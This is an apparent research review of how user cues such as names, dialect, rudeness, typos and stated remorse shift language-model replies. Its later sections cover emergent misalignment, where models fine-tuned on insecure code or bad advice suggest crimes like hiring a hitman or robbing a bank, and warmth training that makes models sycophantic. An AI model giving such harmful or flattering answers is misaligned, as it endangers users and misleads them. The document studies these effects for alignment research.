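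In *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026) gave seven models six kinds of cue and found correlations of 0.91 to 0.96 between the cues. These figures aren't directly comparable with the 0.66, because they correlated the replies themselves, while Tonneau and colleagues correlated the changes from a baseline. Some jobs pay far more than others, so two sets of salary recommendations will agree closely whatever the cue, and all the correlations for salaries were above 0.98. Subtracting the baseline removes this agreement and leaves only what the cue has added.

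Weeber and colleagues also found that gaps between groups depended on the cue. They tested 24 combinations of task and attribute (age, gender or race). A name in the system prompt produced a significant gap in one combination, a real earlier conversation in nine, and an explicit statement by the user in 20. Another cue produced the same differences between groups for only two of the nine gaps from real conversations. On some tasks, conversations tended to give higher results for Black users than for White users, while explicit statements did the opposite.

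Weeber and colleagues conclude that when a conversation or even a name hints at a user's group, models do not seem to link it to what they represent when the user states the group outright. They suggest that models may treat an explicit statement as a request for a tailored answer. Both ideas fit the results, but the study measured only replies, so it can't show what the models represented. If models linked names to groups only weakly, as the guesses in the table suggest, their replies would look much the same.

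### Topics and habits of writing

If earlier conversations reveal so little about race, something else in them must be changing the replies. Neplenbroek and colleagues looked for it by placing real conversations before 50 questions from each of the five areas that Kearney and colleagues had studied. Where salary recommendations differed significantly between groups, the largest gap averaged $360 and never exceeded $571, but individual conversations could move the recommendation by as much as $20,000.

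The topic of the conversation predicted the advice better than the user's background did. A statistical model based on topic, style and demographics explained 78% of the variation in Llama's salary recommendations in one dataset, and topics were its strongest predictors. Llama tended to recommend higher salaries in conversations about luxury travel and lower ones in conversations about budgets or job searches. Gemma's recommendations to two users from the same group differed by $1,494 on average if they had discussed the same topic and by $1,678 if they had not. For users from different groups, the figures were almost the same, at $1,508 and $1,681.

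Conversation topics can create gaps between groups even if the model doesn't infer which group a user belongs to. Younger people talked about job searches more often, and those conversations led to lower recommended salaries, so younger people got slightly lower recommendations on average. Topics don't fully explain the gaps, because including them in the analysis reduced the apparent influence of demographics by only about 14%.

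A reaction to topic may also not always be a reaction to wording. A model that recommends a higher salary after a conversation about luxury travel may have inferred that the user is rich. This is plausible because the "five-star" edits changed the reading of socioeconomic status in six of ten pairs. Other links are much harder to explain by any estimate of the user. For instance, people who had talked about pets were more likely to be told to see a doctor.

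Priest (2026), in *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, tested the effect of writing style on complaints about American financial companies while holding the content roughly constant. Two language models rewrote each complaint in 36 styles, representing combinations of age, education, class and place, and were told to keep every fact. Three AI systems then decided whether the customer should get money, some other remedy or nothing. Styles associated with older, better educated and richer people did slightly better, but no gap in the share who got money exceeded half a percentage point. Two versions of the same complaint got different decisions about money 2.6% to 6.3% of the time.

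For one of the systems, Priest estimated how much of the variation between versions of a complaint came from the type of person the style was meant to represent. Only 1.6% came from effects that appeared with both rewriting models. Most of the rest came from the choice of rewriting model, the particular phrasing, the order of the options and random variation. If the system was estimating the writer's background, that could explain at most 1.6% of the variation, unless the two rewriting models portrayed the same background very differently.

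The gaps were far more closely associated with vocabulary, grammar and politeness than with the content of the complaints. They were also larger when one of the systems could recognise the intended background from the text. We would expect this if the systems infer who the user is, but also if they only react to wording, because a style that is easier to recognise usually differs more in its wording.

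### An experiment that could decide

None of these experiments measures how much of an ordinary cue's effect depends on the model's estimate of the user. Measuring this would require changing the cue and the estimate separately, as in the turbulence example, but with many questions and several kinds of cue.

The first step would be to find a cue that reliably changes a current model's replies. The experimenter would then run each question with and without the cue, and record the activations h_cue and h_plain. If ŵ is the probe's direction scaled to length one, the activations

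h′ = h_cue − [(h_cue − h_plain) · ŵ] ŵ

keep everything the cue changed except the reading of the user, which returns to its value without the cue. Suppose dialect lowers a recommended salary by $400, and the gap shrinks to $100 when the reading stays fixed. About three quarters of the effect would then depend on the reading. The reverse test would leave the dialect out and give the model only the change in the reading. If user inference is at work, the recommendation should fall by roughly $300.

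The direction would also have to work for cues that weren't used to find it. An experimenter could train the probe on conversations where users state their background, then test it on names, dialects and topics. If holding the reading along that one direction constant cancels the effects of all these cues, the natural explanation is that the model has a shared estimate of the user. Needing a separate direction for each cue would make the wording explanation more likely.

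The probe must also track the user rather than anyone the user mentions. Its education reading should rise less for a user who mentions a sister's doctorate than for a user who has one. The test is worth repeating with directions for formality and length, since pushing the model towards "educated" may also change both.

*Measuring Mechanistic Independence* (2025) offers a partial template for such work. It switches off individual features inside a model, then separately measures how well the model still matches names to demographic groups and how strongly it still matches occupations to those groups. If stereotyping by occupation falls while the model can still match names to groups, the two depend at least partly on different features. In its tasks, the model labels words, so they would need adapting to conversations in which a user wants help with something else.

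Even a careful version of the test could miss the model's estimate of the user if that estimate is spread over several directions, as *Tracing the Latent Threads* suggests it is for race. A large drop in the cue's effect would therefore be good evidence that the model infers something about the user, while a small drop would be weaker evidence that it doesn't.

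## Does a rude or careless message get a worse answer?

Rudeness and carelessness are useful cues to test because the mixture formula predicts whether they should make the answer better or worse. In the invented forum, a typo lowered the predicted accuracy, and rudeness should do the same if rude posts in the training data tend to get worse replies. The effect should be clearest in a model that has only been pre-trained, since post-training teaches models to answer everyone helpfully.

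The prediction that a rude message gets a worse answer assumes that rude messages in the training data tend to be followed by worse answers, which the experiments on politeness did not check. Angry threads may be full of bad answers, but an expert on a technical forum may also give a brief, correct reply to a curt question.

### Two early results that conflict

Yin, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Should We Respect LLMs?*, wrote prompts at eight levels of politeness in English, Chinese and Japanese, and had native speakers rank them. The English test used 5,700 MMLU questions. These are the percentages answered correctly at four of the levels:

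| Prompt | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Llama 2 70B, chat version | Llama 2 70B, before post-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most polite (level 8) | 60.0 | 75.8 | 55.1 | 54.7 |
| Level 4 | 57.9 | 79.1 | 51.7 | 52.3 |
| Level 2 | 57.1 | 76.6 | 51.3 | 54.1 |
| Rudest (level 1) | 51.9 | 76.5 | 28.4 | 51.2 |

Most of the drop in scores came at the last step, when the prompts went from curt to openly abusive. GPT-3.5 lost about five points there and the chat version of Llama 2 lost 23, while GPT-4 lost almost nothing.

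Llama's 28.4% is close to the 25% it would get by guessing, but refusals may explain the score instead. In another of the study's tasks, it often refused to answer the rudest prompts, and a refusal on MMLU would count as a wrong answer. If it refused half the questions and answered the rest as well as usual, it would score about 28%.

The last column is the closest to a direct test of the prediction. Before post-training, Llama 2 scored 3.5 points lower on the rudest prompts than on the most polite ones. The drop is in the expected direction but small, and most differences between politeness levels were not significant. The chat version's drop was more than seven times as large, so post-training seems to have increased the sensitivity to rudeness. The comparison is slightly uneven because Yin and colleagues had to adapt the prompts for the untuned model.

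In Chinese and Japanese, the results fit the prediction only at the rudest level, where GPT-3.5 scored lowest. Its best Japanese score came at the second-rudest level, and in Chinese it did worse on the most polite prompts than on the moderate ones.

Tone also affected summaries of news articles, but mainly their length. The summaries got shorter as the English prompts became less polite, except that GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 wrote longer ones again for the rudest prompts. Yin and colleagues suggest that the models learned this from text in which both formal instructions and heated arguments tend to be long. The quality scores barely changed, so a model can learn to link tone with length without writing worse summaries.

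In *Mind Your Tone*, Dobariya and Kumar (2025) got the opposite result with GPT-4o. They wrote 50 multiple-choice questions in five tones and ran each version ten times. Accuracy rose steadily with rudeness, from 80.8% for very polite prompts to 84.8% for very rude ones. Their insults were milder than those in Yin's earlier study. A typical one was "You poor creature, do you even know how to solve this?", while Yin's rudest prompt called the model a scumbag.

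With 50 questions, each is worth two percentage points, so the four-point gap amounts to two questions. The difference was highly significant across the ten runs, but repeating the same questions shows only how consistently GPT-4o answers them, and gives little evidence of how tone would affect other questions. If tone changed the answers to just two questions at random, both changes would favour the same tone half the time.

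### What larger tests found

Dobariya and Kumar did not reproduce the result when they repeated the experiment in February 2026. Their second paper, *Mind Your Tone* (2026), reports that GPT-4o scored 82.2% on the same 50 questions with very polite prompts and 82.6% with very rude ones. They also tested 570 MMLU questions, ten from each of 57 subjects, and added flattery and threats to the tones.

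In July 2026, Kumar and Dobariya published *Understanding Tone-Dependent Inference Cost in Large Language Models*, which reports a further test on an MMLU sample of the same size. They made the opening sentences roughly equal in length and asked the models to reason step by step before answering. The table compares the percentages of correct answers in the two MMLU tests.

| Model | Test | Very polite | Neutral | Very rude | Threatening |
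|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May | 81.0 | 81.3 | 81.2 | 79.3 |
| GPT-4o | July | 88.5 | 87.8 | 88.2 | 88.7 |
| GPT-5-nano | May | 80.3 | 82.4 | 78.0 | 71.2 |
| GPT-5-nano | July | 86.3 | 86.4 | 87.0 | 86.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | May | 90.0 | 89.4 | 90.0 | 90.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | July | 88.5 | 90.1 | 87.7 | 88.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | May | 72.6 | 70.9 | 67.0 | 64.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | July | 86.5 | 88.3 | 86.0 | 87.0 |

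In the May test, threats lowered GPT-5-nano's score by 11 points and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite's by nearly seven. Flattery lowered Flash Lite's score even more, to 60.5%, when the prompt called the model the greatest of inventions. This is evidence against a simple link between rudeness and error, since there is no obvious reason why praise should lead to worse text than a death threat.

The large drops disappeared in July. Step-by-step reasoning may have prevented them, because an irrelevant opening is less likely to determine the answer if the model works through the problem first. However, the tone sentences had also changed, so it isn't clear from the comparison which change was responsible.

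In *Does Tone Change the Answer?*, Cai, Shen and colleagues (2025) used more questions per subject, 1,446 in all from six subjects. They compared very polite, neutral and very rude versions on GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 4 Scout. Very rude prompts did worse in 27 of 36 comparisons, better in five and the same in four. Only three differences were significant, all in philosophy or law, and very rude prompts did worse in each. The largest was 3.2 points. When the researchers pooled the subjects into sciences and humanities, tone changed each model's accuracy by less than two points.

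In *Prompting Science Report 1*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School tested ordinary courtesy instead of insults. They began each of 198 doctoral-level science questions with either "Please answer the following question" or "I order you to answer the following question", and asked each version 100 times. GPT-4o showed no significant overall difference. GPT-4o mini answered about 6.6% more of the questions correctly in most of the 100 attempts when the prompt said "please", but showed no difference under the two stricter standards, which required 90 or 100 correct answers.

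Wording can matter a great deal for a particular question, even though the gains and losses cancel out over a whole exam. The choice between "please" and "I order you" changed GPT-4o's success rate on one question by 61 percentage points, and on another by 63 points in the opposite direction. These were the most extreme of 198 questions, but the differences are far too large to be chance variation between runs.

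Studies of emotion have found similar results. In *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?* (2026), Zhao, Yang and colleagues tested three open models on questions from six benchmarks, after adding a sentence before the questions that expressed anger, disgust, fear, sadness, happiness or surprise. Most changes in accuracy were close to zero, especially in mathematics and medicine. Results varied more on questions about social situations, perhaps because the user's feelings seem more relevant there. Changing "I am angry" to "I am extremely angry" made little difference on medical questions. In *The Role of Emotional Stimuli and Intensity* (2026), adding angry text written by people changed accuracy by about 0.1%, while adding encouragement raised it by about 2%.

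Tone may have a larger effect on the quality of longer replies. *No Universal Courtesy* (Mehta, Saxena and colleagues, 2026) rated 22,500 replies from five models in English, Hindi and Spanish on eight qualities, including clarity, depth and toxicity. Polite prompts raised the average rating by up to 11%, but Spanish prompts worked best when they were assertive, and Hindi prompts when they were deferential. The ratings did not measure correctness, so a reply that answered an insult coldly could score lower even if its facts were right.

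On balance, models do slightly worse with rude prompts than with neutral ones on questions with a single right answer, usually by less than three points. Some models show no effect or do slightly better with rude prompts. The larger drops come from older or smaller models responding to extreme language. Politeness has no consistent advantage over a neutral tone. None of these experiments included the strongest models of late 2026, which get fewer such questions wrong. GPT-5-nano already scored above 99% in every tone on the 50 original questions.

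### Why the results disagree

Part of the disagreement arises because rude prompts can also contain instructions that affect the answer. In the July test, the "rude" opening included an order not to waste time or add extra text, although the standing instructions were to reason step by step. GPT-4o's replies were about 17% shorter than with the neutral opening, and its accuracy was 1.2 points higher. Gemini 2.5 Flash also wrote shorter replies, but its accuracy fell by 2.5 points. Whatever the tone, an instruction to be brief could help a model that tends to ramble and harm one that needs the extra steps.

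Flash Lite's mistakes show how a rude opening can lead to a worse answer. Kumar and Dobariya found 25 questions that the model answered correctly after the neutral opening and wrongly after the rude one. In about 20 of them, it chose a plausible wrong option, often after taking a shortcut. In a physics problem about a launch from a moving truck, it applied the standard 45-degree rule after the rude opening and dismissed the truck's speed as irrelevant. After the neutral opening, it worked out the full solution in more than 10,000 tokens.

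Even here, brevity isn't the whole explanation, because Flash Lite's replies to rude prompts were longer on average than its replies to neutral ones. The overall gap was also only 17 questions, so there must have been about eight that the model got right with the rude opening and wrong with the neutral one. A full explanation would have to account for those too.

Another possibility is that models do best with wording that resembles the exam questions they trained on. Yin and colleagues suggest this might explain why very polite prompts did badly in Chinese, where exam questions contain no polite requests. It could also explain why a neutral or blunt prompt sometimes beats a courteous one. Dobariya and Kumar propose a related measure, perplexity, which is low when a text is predictable to a model. If familiarity explains the results, the perplexity of an opening sentence should predict accuracy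 better than people's ratings of its politeness do, but neither group tested this.

In their later paper, Dobariya and Kumar propose a more elaborate explanation, in which tone sends the prompt down one of several routes. A threat might make Gemini 2.5 Flash reason for longer, and make GPT-5-nano devote effort to checking for misuse. They call these routes speculative. As this explanation would predict, Flash's small advantage under threats disappeared in the July test, which had switched off its hidden reasoning. But this is weak support, because many other details also differed between the tests.

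Post-training could strengthen or weaken the effect. Llama 2 became more sensitive to abuse after post-training, possibly because it had learned to refuse hostile messages. Later chat models mostly show small effects. This may be because their developers trained them to give good answers to users in any mood, or because the models are more capable. To tell which, researchers would need to compare newer models before and after post-training, as Yin and colleagues did with Llama 2.

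Small samples make the results harder to interpret. On the original 50 questions, Flash Lite scored eight percentage points higher with very rude prompts than with neutral ones, a difference of only four questions. On the 570 MMLU questions, it scored nearly four points lower with very rude prompts.

The number of phrases matters as much as the number of questions. Most of these tests use only one to three sentences to represent a tone, so an odd effect of one sentence can look like an effect of rudeness. Changes unrelated to courtesy can also have larger effects. In the Wharton test, removing an instruction about answer format lowered the share of questions that GPT-4o got right all 100 times by 8.6 percentage points, while replacing "please" with "I order you" did not change that share. A better test would use dozens of rude openings and dozens of neutral ones, then check whether results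 differ more between the two groups than within them.

### Typos and colourful language in patients' messages

Many patients write to medical chatbots in a hurry, though few insult them. Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025), in *The Medium is the Message*, studied how hurried writing affects medical advice. According to MIT News, the project began when Gourabathina was swapping the gender in patient notes and noticed that formatting errors, such as extra spaces, also changed the models' replies.

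The researchers then altered patients' messages without changing the medical facts. They added typos and extra spaces, inserted uncertain or colourful language, and swapped or removed signs of gender. Four models, including GPT-4, had to decide whether the patient should manage the problem at home, visit a clinic or receive a resource such as a laboratory test. Clinicians had already supplied validated answers. The altered messages made the models 7% to 9% more likely to recommend managing the problem at home, and colourful language had the largest effect.

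These changes are in the direction of the simple prediction, and they matter more than a wrong answer to an exam question because a patient who should see a doctor might stay at home. But uncertain or dramatic language, unlike an insult, can be relevant to a diagnosis. A patient who writes that the pain is "maybe a bit worse" has reported something different from one who writes that it is worse.

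Medical Economics reports that, in follow-up work, changes in style or tone did not affect clinicians' decisions. If clinicians saw nothing medically important in the changes, they probably should not have affected the models' answers either. The extra spaces are even harder to justify as evidence, because they carry no information about symptoms and very little about the patient.

It is less clear that the models were treating the patients as careless people. They may have recognised a kind of writer, which could shift their answers consistently towards less care. Or they may have become less reliable because the text looked less like the medical notes in their training data, which would be expected to increase errors of every kind. The shift towards home care gives some support to the first explanation, but a model could produce the same shift by treating a badly written note as less serious,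 without estimating anything about the writer.

### Bugs that lead to more bugs

The clearest support for the prediction comes from programming. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues at OpenAI, 2021) describes Codex, an early model for completing code. When the prompt contained code with subtle bugs, Codex wrote worse code than it was capable of writing. This gap persisted when the prompt also told Codex to write correct code, and it was wider in larger models.

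The reasoning about the forum applies here too, since a file with several mistakes probably comes from a programmer who will make more. The problem got worse with greater ability because a larger model is better at recognising and imitating poor code. In the politeness tests, however, GPT-4 was steadier than GPT-3.5.

The difference may come from who is supposed to be writing. A model that completes a program writes as the same programmer, so earlier mistakes are direct evidence about later ones. An assistant writes as someone other than the user, and post-training gives it practice in staying helpful when the user isn't. An insult from the user is therefore much weaker evidence about the reply than a bug is about the next line of the same file.

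Later code models had the same weakness. In *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs*, Dinh, Zhao and colleagues (2023) gave models half-finished programs in which a small change, such as a reversed operator, was likely to cause an error. One such change cut the success rate of CodeGen, an open model with two billion parameters, by more than half. Not all of this drop comes from imitation, because a reversed operator can break the finished program even if every line the model adds is good, unless those lines work around the problem.

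Current coding assistants can also run a program's tests and correct faulty lines, so they have a chance to catch an error that Codex would have continued. The relevant experiment would check whether they write worse new code in a project full of old bugs when they are free to fix those bugs. Doing well on an isolated bug would not show that they avoid this problem, because a large project contains many more examples of poor code to copy.

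Hostility seems to do less harm than bugs. In *When Does Personality Composition Matter for Multi-Agent LLM Teams?* (2026), researchers instructed Claude agents to be disagreeable while they built software together. The agents called each other incompetent and mocked each other's code as "kindergarten-level", yet they completed about as many milestones as ordinary teams (a difference of 0.06 standard deviations, which was not significant). Their insults came with usable information about what was missing from the program.

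### A user who shows no remorse

A message can also make its writer look bad without being rude to the model. In *Does your AI perform badly*, Natalie Cargill, a former trial lawyer, describes an informal test of Claude Opus 4.6. Cargill started five conversations, each time posing as a man sentenced to 18 months for seriously assaulting his wife. His opening messages ranged from deeply remorseful to neutral to "honestly can't say I regret it". In each conversation, he then asked for a letter telling a court that he couldn't attend because of a dentist's appointment.

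Cargill thinks the right response is to refuse, because the excuse would fail and missing court could lead to arrest. In every version, Claude gave the man the main warnings and advised him to speak to a solicitor. In the remorseful versions, it declined to write the letter and explained what a court would accept. It wrote the letter in the two unrepentant versions, but the one for the man with no regrets was short and poor.

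Five conversations, each run once, are weak evidence because the same prompt might have produced a different reply on another run. Claude had also responded more warmly to the remorseful man before his final request, so some of the difference could come from Claude continuing in the tone it had already set.

Cargill suggests that the model may form an impression of the user's character and try less hard for someone it judges to be bad. She also offers a rival explanation, that the worse result comes from sycophancy. A remorseful man seems open to advice, while an unrepentant one seems to want the letter without a lecture, so Claude may have given each what he appeared to want.

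She argues that AI should follow something like the cab-rank rule, which requires barristers to take any suitable case they are free to take, however unpopular the client. A person's intent to cause harm is a reasonable ground for refusing to help with an assault, but not for writing them a bad letter to a court, which protects nobody. The unrepentant man arguably needs the warning more.

An experimenter could test the two explanations by varying remorse and the wish for advice separately. The unrepentant man could ask for blunt legal advice and the remorseful man could insist on getting his letter, with each conversation repeated many times. If Claude is being sycophantic, the remorseful man should now get the letter, but if it is reacting to character, the unrepentant man should still get the worse help.

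## Why does training in one trait bring others with it?

Cargill tested whether a model forms an impression of its user's character. An assistant also has a character, in the sense that its replies show fairly stable traits such as patience, caution or warmth. Developers adjust these traits with further training, and changing one often changes others unintentionally. One explanation, which also applies to cues in a prompt, is that traits that go together in the people who write text also go together in a model that has learned to predict that text.

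In *The Persona Selection Model* (2026), Anthropic researchers Marks, Lindsey and Olah turn this idea into a general account of AI assistants. During pre-training, a model learns to imitate many characters, including real people, fictional ones and other AI systems. Post-training selects and refines one of them, which they call the Assistant, and users mostly interact with that character. They acknowledge that others had the idea first, including Andreas, whose small network learned three types of author from an invented encyclopedia.

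Suppose a training example consists of a prompt x and a reply y. The account asks what sort of character would say y in response to x, and predicts that training on the example will make the Assistant more like that character in other ways too. In the mixture formula, a cue changed the weights on different types of writer for a single reply. Here, training changes the weights for every later prompt. For two characters, A and B, Bayes' rule gives

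odds of A against B after the example = odds before × P(y | x, A) / P(y | x, B).

Like the mixture formula, this is an idealisation, and it is a better guide to the direction of the change than to its size.

### Insecure code and bad advice

The best-known evidence comes from *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (*Nature*, 2026). Betley, Warncke and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks. In each one, a user asked for help with a program, and the reply was code with a security flaw and no comment. As expected, the model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on new tasks. But it also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. For example, it suggested that a bored user look through the medicine cabinet for expired medication, and it suggested a hitman to a user who had had enough of her husband. This effect is called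 emergent misalignment, and CrowdStrike suspected it in DeepSeek-R1.

To measure it, Betley and colleagues asked eight open-ended questions many times and had GPT-4o score each answer from 0 to 100, once for harm and once for coherence. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, while the original model never did. GPT-4.1, a newer model, gave them about 50% of the time. But the eight questions were a selection, and Nadaf (2026) points out in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that the rate was only 6% on a wider set of 48 questions fixed in advance.

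Two comparisons help to rule out simpler explanations. Models trained on secure code for the same kind of task did not become misaligned, so fine-tuning on code was not itself the cause. Models trained to comply with harmful requests did so, but they did not give similarly harmful answers to innocent requests. The insecure-code models mostly refused openly harmful requests but gave harmful answers to harmless ones.

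The effect also doesn't depend on undoing post-training, because it appeared in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, which had only been pre-trained. That model answered every question with code, so Betley and colleagues had to place their questions inside a web application. This makes the result less clear-cut, because a line of script that displays "join my cult" could count as either insecure code or broader misalignment.

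The training data doesn't have to be code. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI generated 6,000 questions in each of several subjects, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance, and trained GPT-4o on wrong answers to them. Training on any one of these subjects made the model broadly misaligned. For example, after training on bad car maintenance advice, it suggested that a user who needed money quickly rob a bank. Subtly wrong answers had a slightly larger effect than absurd ones, such as telling someone never to see a doctor.

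Owain Evans, who supervised the insecure-code study, favours an explanation similar to that of Marks and colleagues. In an interview summarised by Qureshi, he suggests that fine-tuning sometimes changes the model's conception of the character it is playing.

### The same code, on request

If the effect of training depends on the character behind the code, the same code should have a different effect when there is an innocent reason for writing it. Betley and colleagues tested this by training a model on the same insecure code but changing the prompts so that the user explicitly asked for it, for instance to teach a security class, and the broad misalignment did not appear.

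One remedy is inoculation prompting, in which developers change the training prompts so that an unwanted reply becomes acceptable behaviour. Marks and colleagues compare this to praising a child for playing a bully in a school play rather than for bullying. Similarly, someone who writes insecure code because a teacher asked for it is being helpful, while someone who slips it into a stranger's program is either incompetent or malicious.

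Another possible explanation involves no character. If the model already gives a reply a high probability, the loss on that reply is low, so training on it changes the model very little. Asking for insecure code makes insecure code more probable, so the training may have no broad effect because there is less to learn. An experimenter could separate the two explanations by comparing two prompts that make the insecure code equally probable, only one of which gives an innocent reason for it.

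The contrast also doesn't appear in every model. Nadaf fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on both versions of the data and asked the resulting models the eight questions. The models trained on unrequested insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, compared with 4.5% to 8.0% for those trained on the educational version, which is the reverse of what the account predicts. Nadaf did find a small difference in the expected direction in the first training step, where the version without an innocent reason pushed the model slightly harder towards misaligned answers, even though the code was identical. At least in this model, that early difference did not show up in the answers after training.

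### How many programmers are malicious?

In the online discussion of *The Persona Selection Model*, one critic objected that insecure code is poor evidence of malice, because many programmers are careless or badly trained and very few want to harm their users. Suppose that one programmer in 1,000 is malicious, and that a malicious programmer is 50 times as likely as any other to write a given piece of insecure code. Seeing the code changes the odds of malice from 1:999 to 50:999, so the probability rises from 0.1% to about 4.8%, which is still low. The critic concluded that a model trained on such code should behave like a well-meaning but sloppy programmer, and that widespread malice in the model would count against the paper's account. The critic also suspected that the account's defenders would have claimed support from either result.

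Marks replied that the relevant comparison is with the original model. The account predicts that malicious answers will become more common than before, which requires only that

P(insecure code | malicious) > P(insecure code | not malicious).

This explanation doesn't require most people who write insecure code to be malicious, and most of the fine-tuned model's answers aren't malicious. Marks also disputed that the training data looked like ordinary carelessness. He estimated that about a sixth of the examples include an unrequested command that lets anyone read, change or run a file. In others, the model has only a few lines to fill in and always includes a flaw. The critic thought the command was more ordinary than it sounds, since many developers use it just to get rid of an error message.

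Marks is right about what the account needs, but the arithmetic raises a further difficulty for both sides. The 4.8% comes from one example, and the model was trained on 6,000. Suppose there are 200 careless programmers for every malicious one, and that careless programmers leave a flaw in one task out of five while malicious ones leave a flaw in every task. Each flawed reply then multiplies the odds of malice by five. After four in a row, the odds rise from 1:200 to 625:200, so malice is the more likely explanation. After 6,000, it would be nearly certain.

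The rarity of malicious programmers is therefore a weaker objection than it seems, because nobody makes careless mistakes 6,000 times out of 6,000. But by the same reasoning, the model should be malicious almost all the time, and the measured rates are only 6% and 20%. Strict Bayesian updating on these two characters correctly predicts the direction of the change but greatly overestimates its size. Training may shift the weight on each character much less than Bayes' rule would, or much of the weight may go to other characters, such as someone who writes bad code but is otherwise decent.

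When Wang and colleagues mixed secure code into the insecure code, mild misalignment appeared once 75% of the examples were insecure. With health advice, 25% bad examples were enough. We would expect such a threshold if a mixed record suggests carelessness and a uniformly bad one suggests intent, but a smaller share of bad data would probably have a weaker effect whatever the explanation.

Marks and colleagues cite an experiment that avoids most of this dispute because it involves no malice. Training a model to use archaic names for birds led it to state that the United States has 38 states, as it did between 1876 and 1889. Writers who use such names are more likely than other writers to be from the nineteenth century. Safety training doesn't forbid the names, so the effect can't have come from breaking a rule. The critic accepted that this case was harder to explain away, but noted that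 the internet holds far more modern text than nineteenth-century text and might include hobbyists who like old names.

### Looking for the character inside the model

Wang and colleagues looked for a change of character in GPT-4o's activations. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. They picked the 1,000 features, out of 2.1 million, whose activity had risen most after training on bad advice, and steered the model with each. They then studied the ten that controlled misalignment most strongly.

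The most powerful of these features is most active in ordinary text on quotations from morally dubious characters, so Wang and colleagues named it the "toxic persona" feature. Adding it to the original GPT-4o's activations produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models' activations suppressed them. It also became more active when only 5% of the training data was bad, before any misaligned answers appeared in the tests. Several of the other nine features relate to sarcasm, which makes sense because sarcastic writers also give bad advice.

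Different training data activated different features. Absurdly bad advice mainly activated features for sarcasm and satire, and those models gave more satirical answers. Subtly bad advice activated a feature for understatement. Steering with the toxic persona feature increased recommendations of crime but not factual errors. So the fine-tuned models probably draw on several characters, each of whom would have given the bad advice for a different reason, rather than on a single villain.

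Nadaf used minimal pairs to separate the effect of the character from that of the words. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct processed the same reply twice, once after a system prompt that described the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one that described the speaker as careful. Since the reply was identical, any difference in the activations had to come from the description of the speaker. Nadaf did this for four unrelated subjects and found that the differences lay in largely overlapping directions.

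Blocking these directions throughout fine-tuning on bad advice reduced the share of misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while blocking the same number of random directions made no difference. Adding the directions to a model without any fine-tuning produced up to 45.4% misaligned answers. This is strong evidence that the model had the relevant structure before it saw the bad data. But the block also prevented the model from learning the narrow behaviour it was being trained on, so the experiment doesn't show that the directions are specifically responsible for the spread.

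### How consistent is the character?

A person who gives harmful advice out of malice would presumably know it. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, checked whether the same is true of models by fine-tuning Qwen 2.5 32B on six kinds of bad data and asking the models about themselves. Some of the models that gave harmful answers described themselves as misaligned, while others identified as aligned AI systems. The second group might be playing a hypocrite, but an account that can explain any mismatch as hypocrisy doesn't predict very much.

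*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) offers a different explanation, that training on harmful data damages a model's ability to tell characters apart. When models trained this way filled in questionnaires as various characters, they chose extreme ratings more often and answered less consistently when the same character was asked the same question again. In Qwen3-235B, the internal differences between characters also came to span fewer dimensions. The paper presents this damage as only one aspect of emergent misalignment, and it can occur alongside a change of character. So some of the odd answers may come from a poorly defined character rather than a bad one.

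The form of the request also matters. Betley and colleagues found that the insecure-code models gave more misaligned answers when the question asked for a reply formatted like code. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* presents other models fine-tuned on bad advice. One reader objected that their misalignment appears across topics but only in response to requests for open-ended advice, so it should hardly be called broad.

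Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) tested how far misalignment spreads in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*. They combined three subjects (medicine, finance and sport) with four tasks (giving advice, tutoring, critiquing and summarising), trained a model on bad replies for one combination at a time, and tested it on all twelve. Misalignment carried over well to new subjects but less well to new tasks, partly because some requests leave little room for harm. For example, a reckless summary of a passage about mathematics is harder to write than reckless but coherent advice about savings. Prompts that left more room for harm produced more misaligned answers, so the model could have the same character in every task but fewer opportunities to express it in some.

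### Warmth and accuracy

Many companies want a friendly assistant. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, also published in *Nature*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) of the Oxford Internet Institute tested what else changes when a model is trained to be warmer. They had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 replies from real ChatGPT conversations in a warmer tone with the same content, and fine-tuned five models on the rewritten replies. They then tested the models on general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine.

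The warm models made more mistakes in all four areas, with increases of between 4.9 and 8.6 percentage points. The gap depended on what the user had added to the question:

| Added to the question | Extra errors by warm models, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 |
| Admiration for the model | 5.2 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| A mistaken belief | 11.0 |
| A mistaken belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

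The paper's abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points. This is well above these averages, so it must reflect particular models or conditions. *Reward Bias Substitution* also cites this study on warmth and agreement. In one example, a user who is feeling down says they think the Earth is flat, and the warm model offers sympathy and agrees.

Ibrahim and colleagues expected something like this because people who want to seem kind often soften the truth or avoid contradicting others. The larger gaps for sad or mistaken users fit this explanation. The 7.4-point gap on plain questions fits it less well, since the user has said nothing to contradict.

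The researchers ruled out several other causes. Warm replies were shorter, but controlling for length only reduced the gap to 7.0 points. The warm models evidently kept most of their knowledge, because they did about as well as the original models on MMLU and grade-school mathematics, except for the smallest model, which lost 8.6 points on MMLU. The researchers compared only 50 of the rewritten training replies with their original versions, so the rewriting may have made some replies less accurate.

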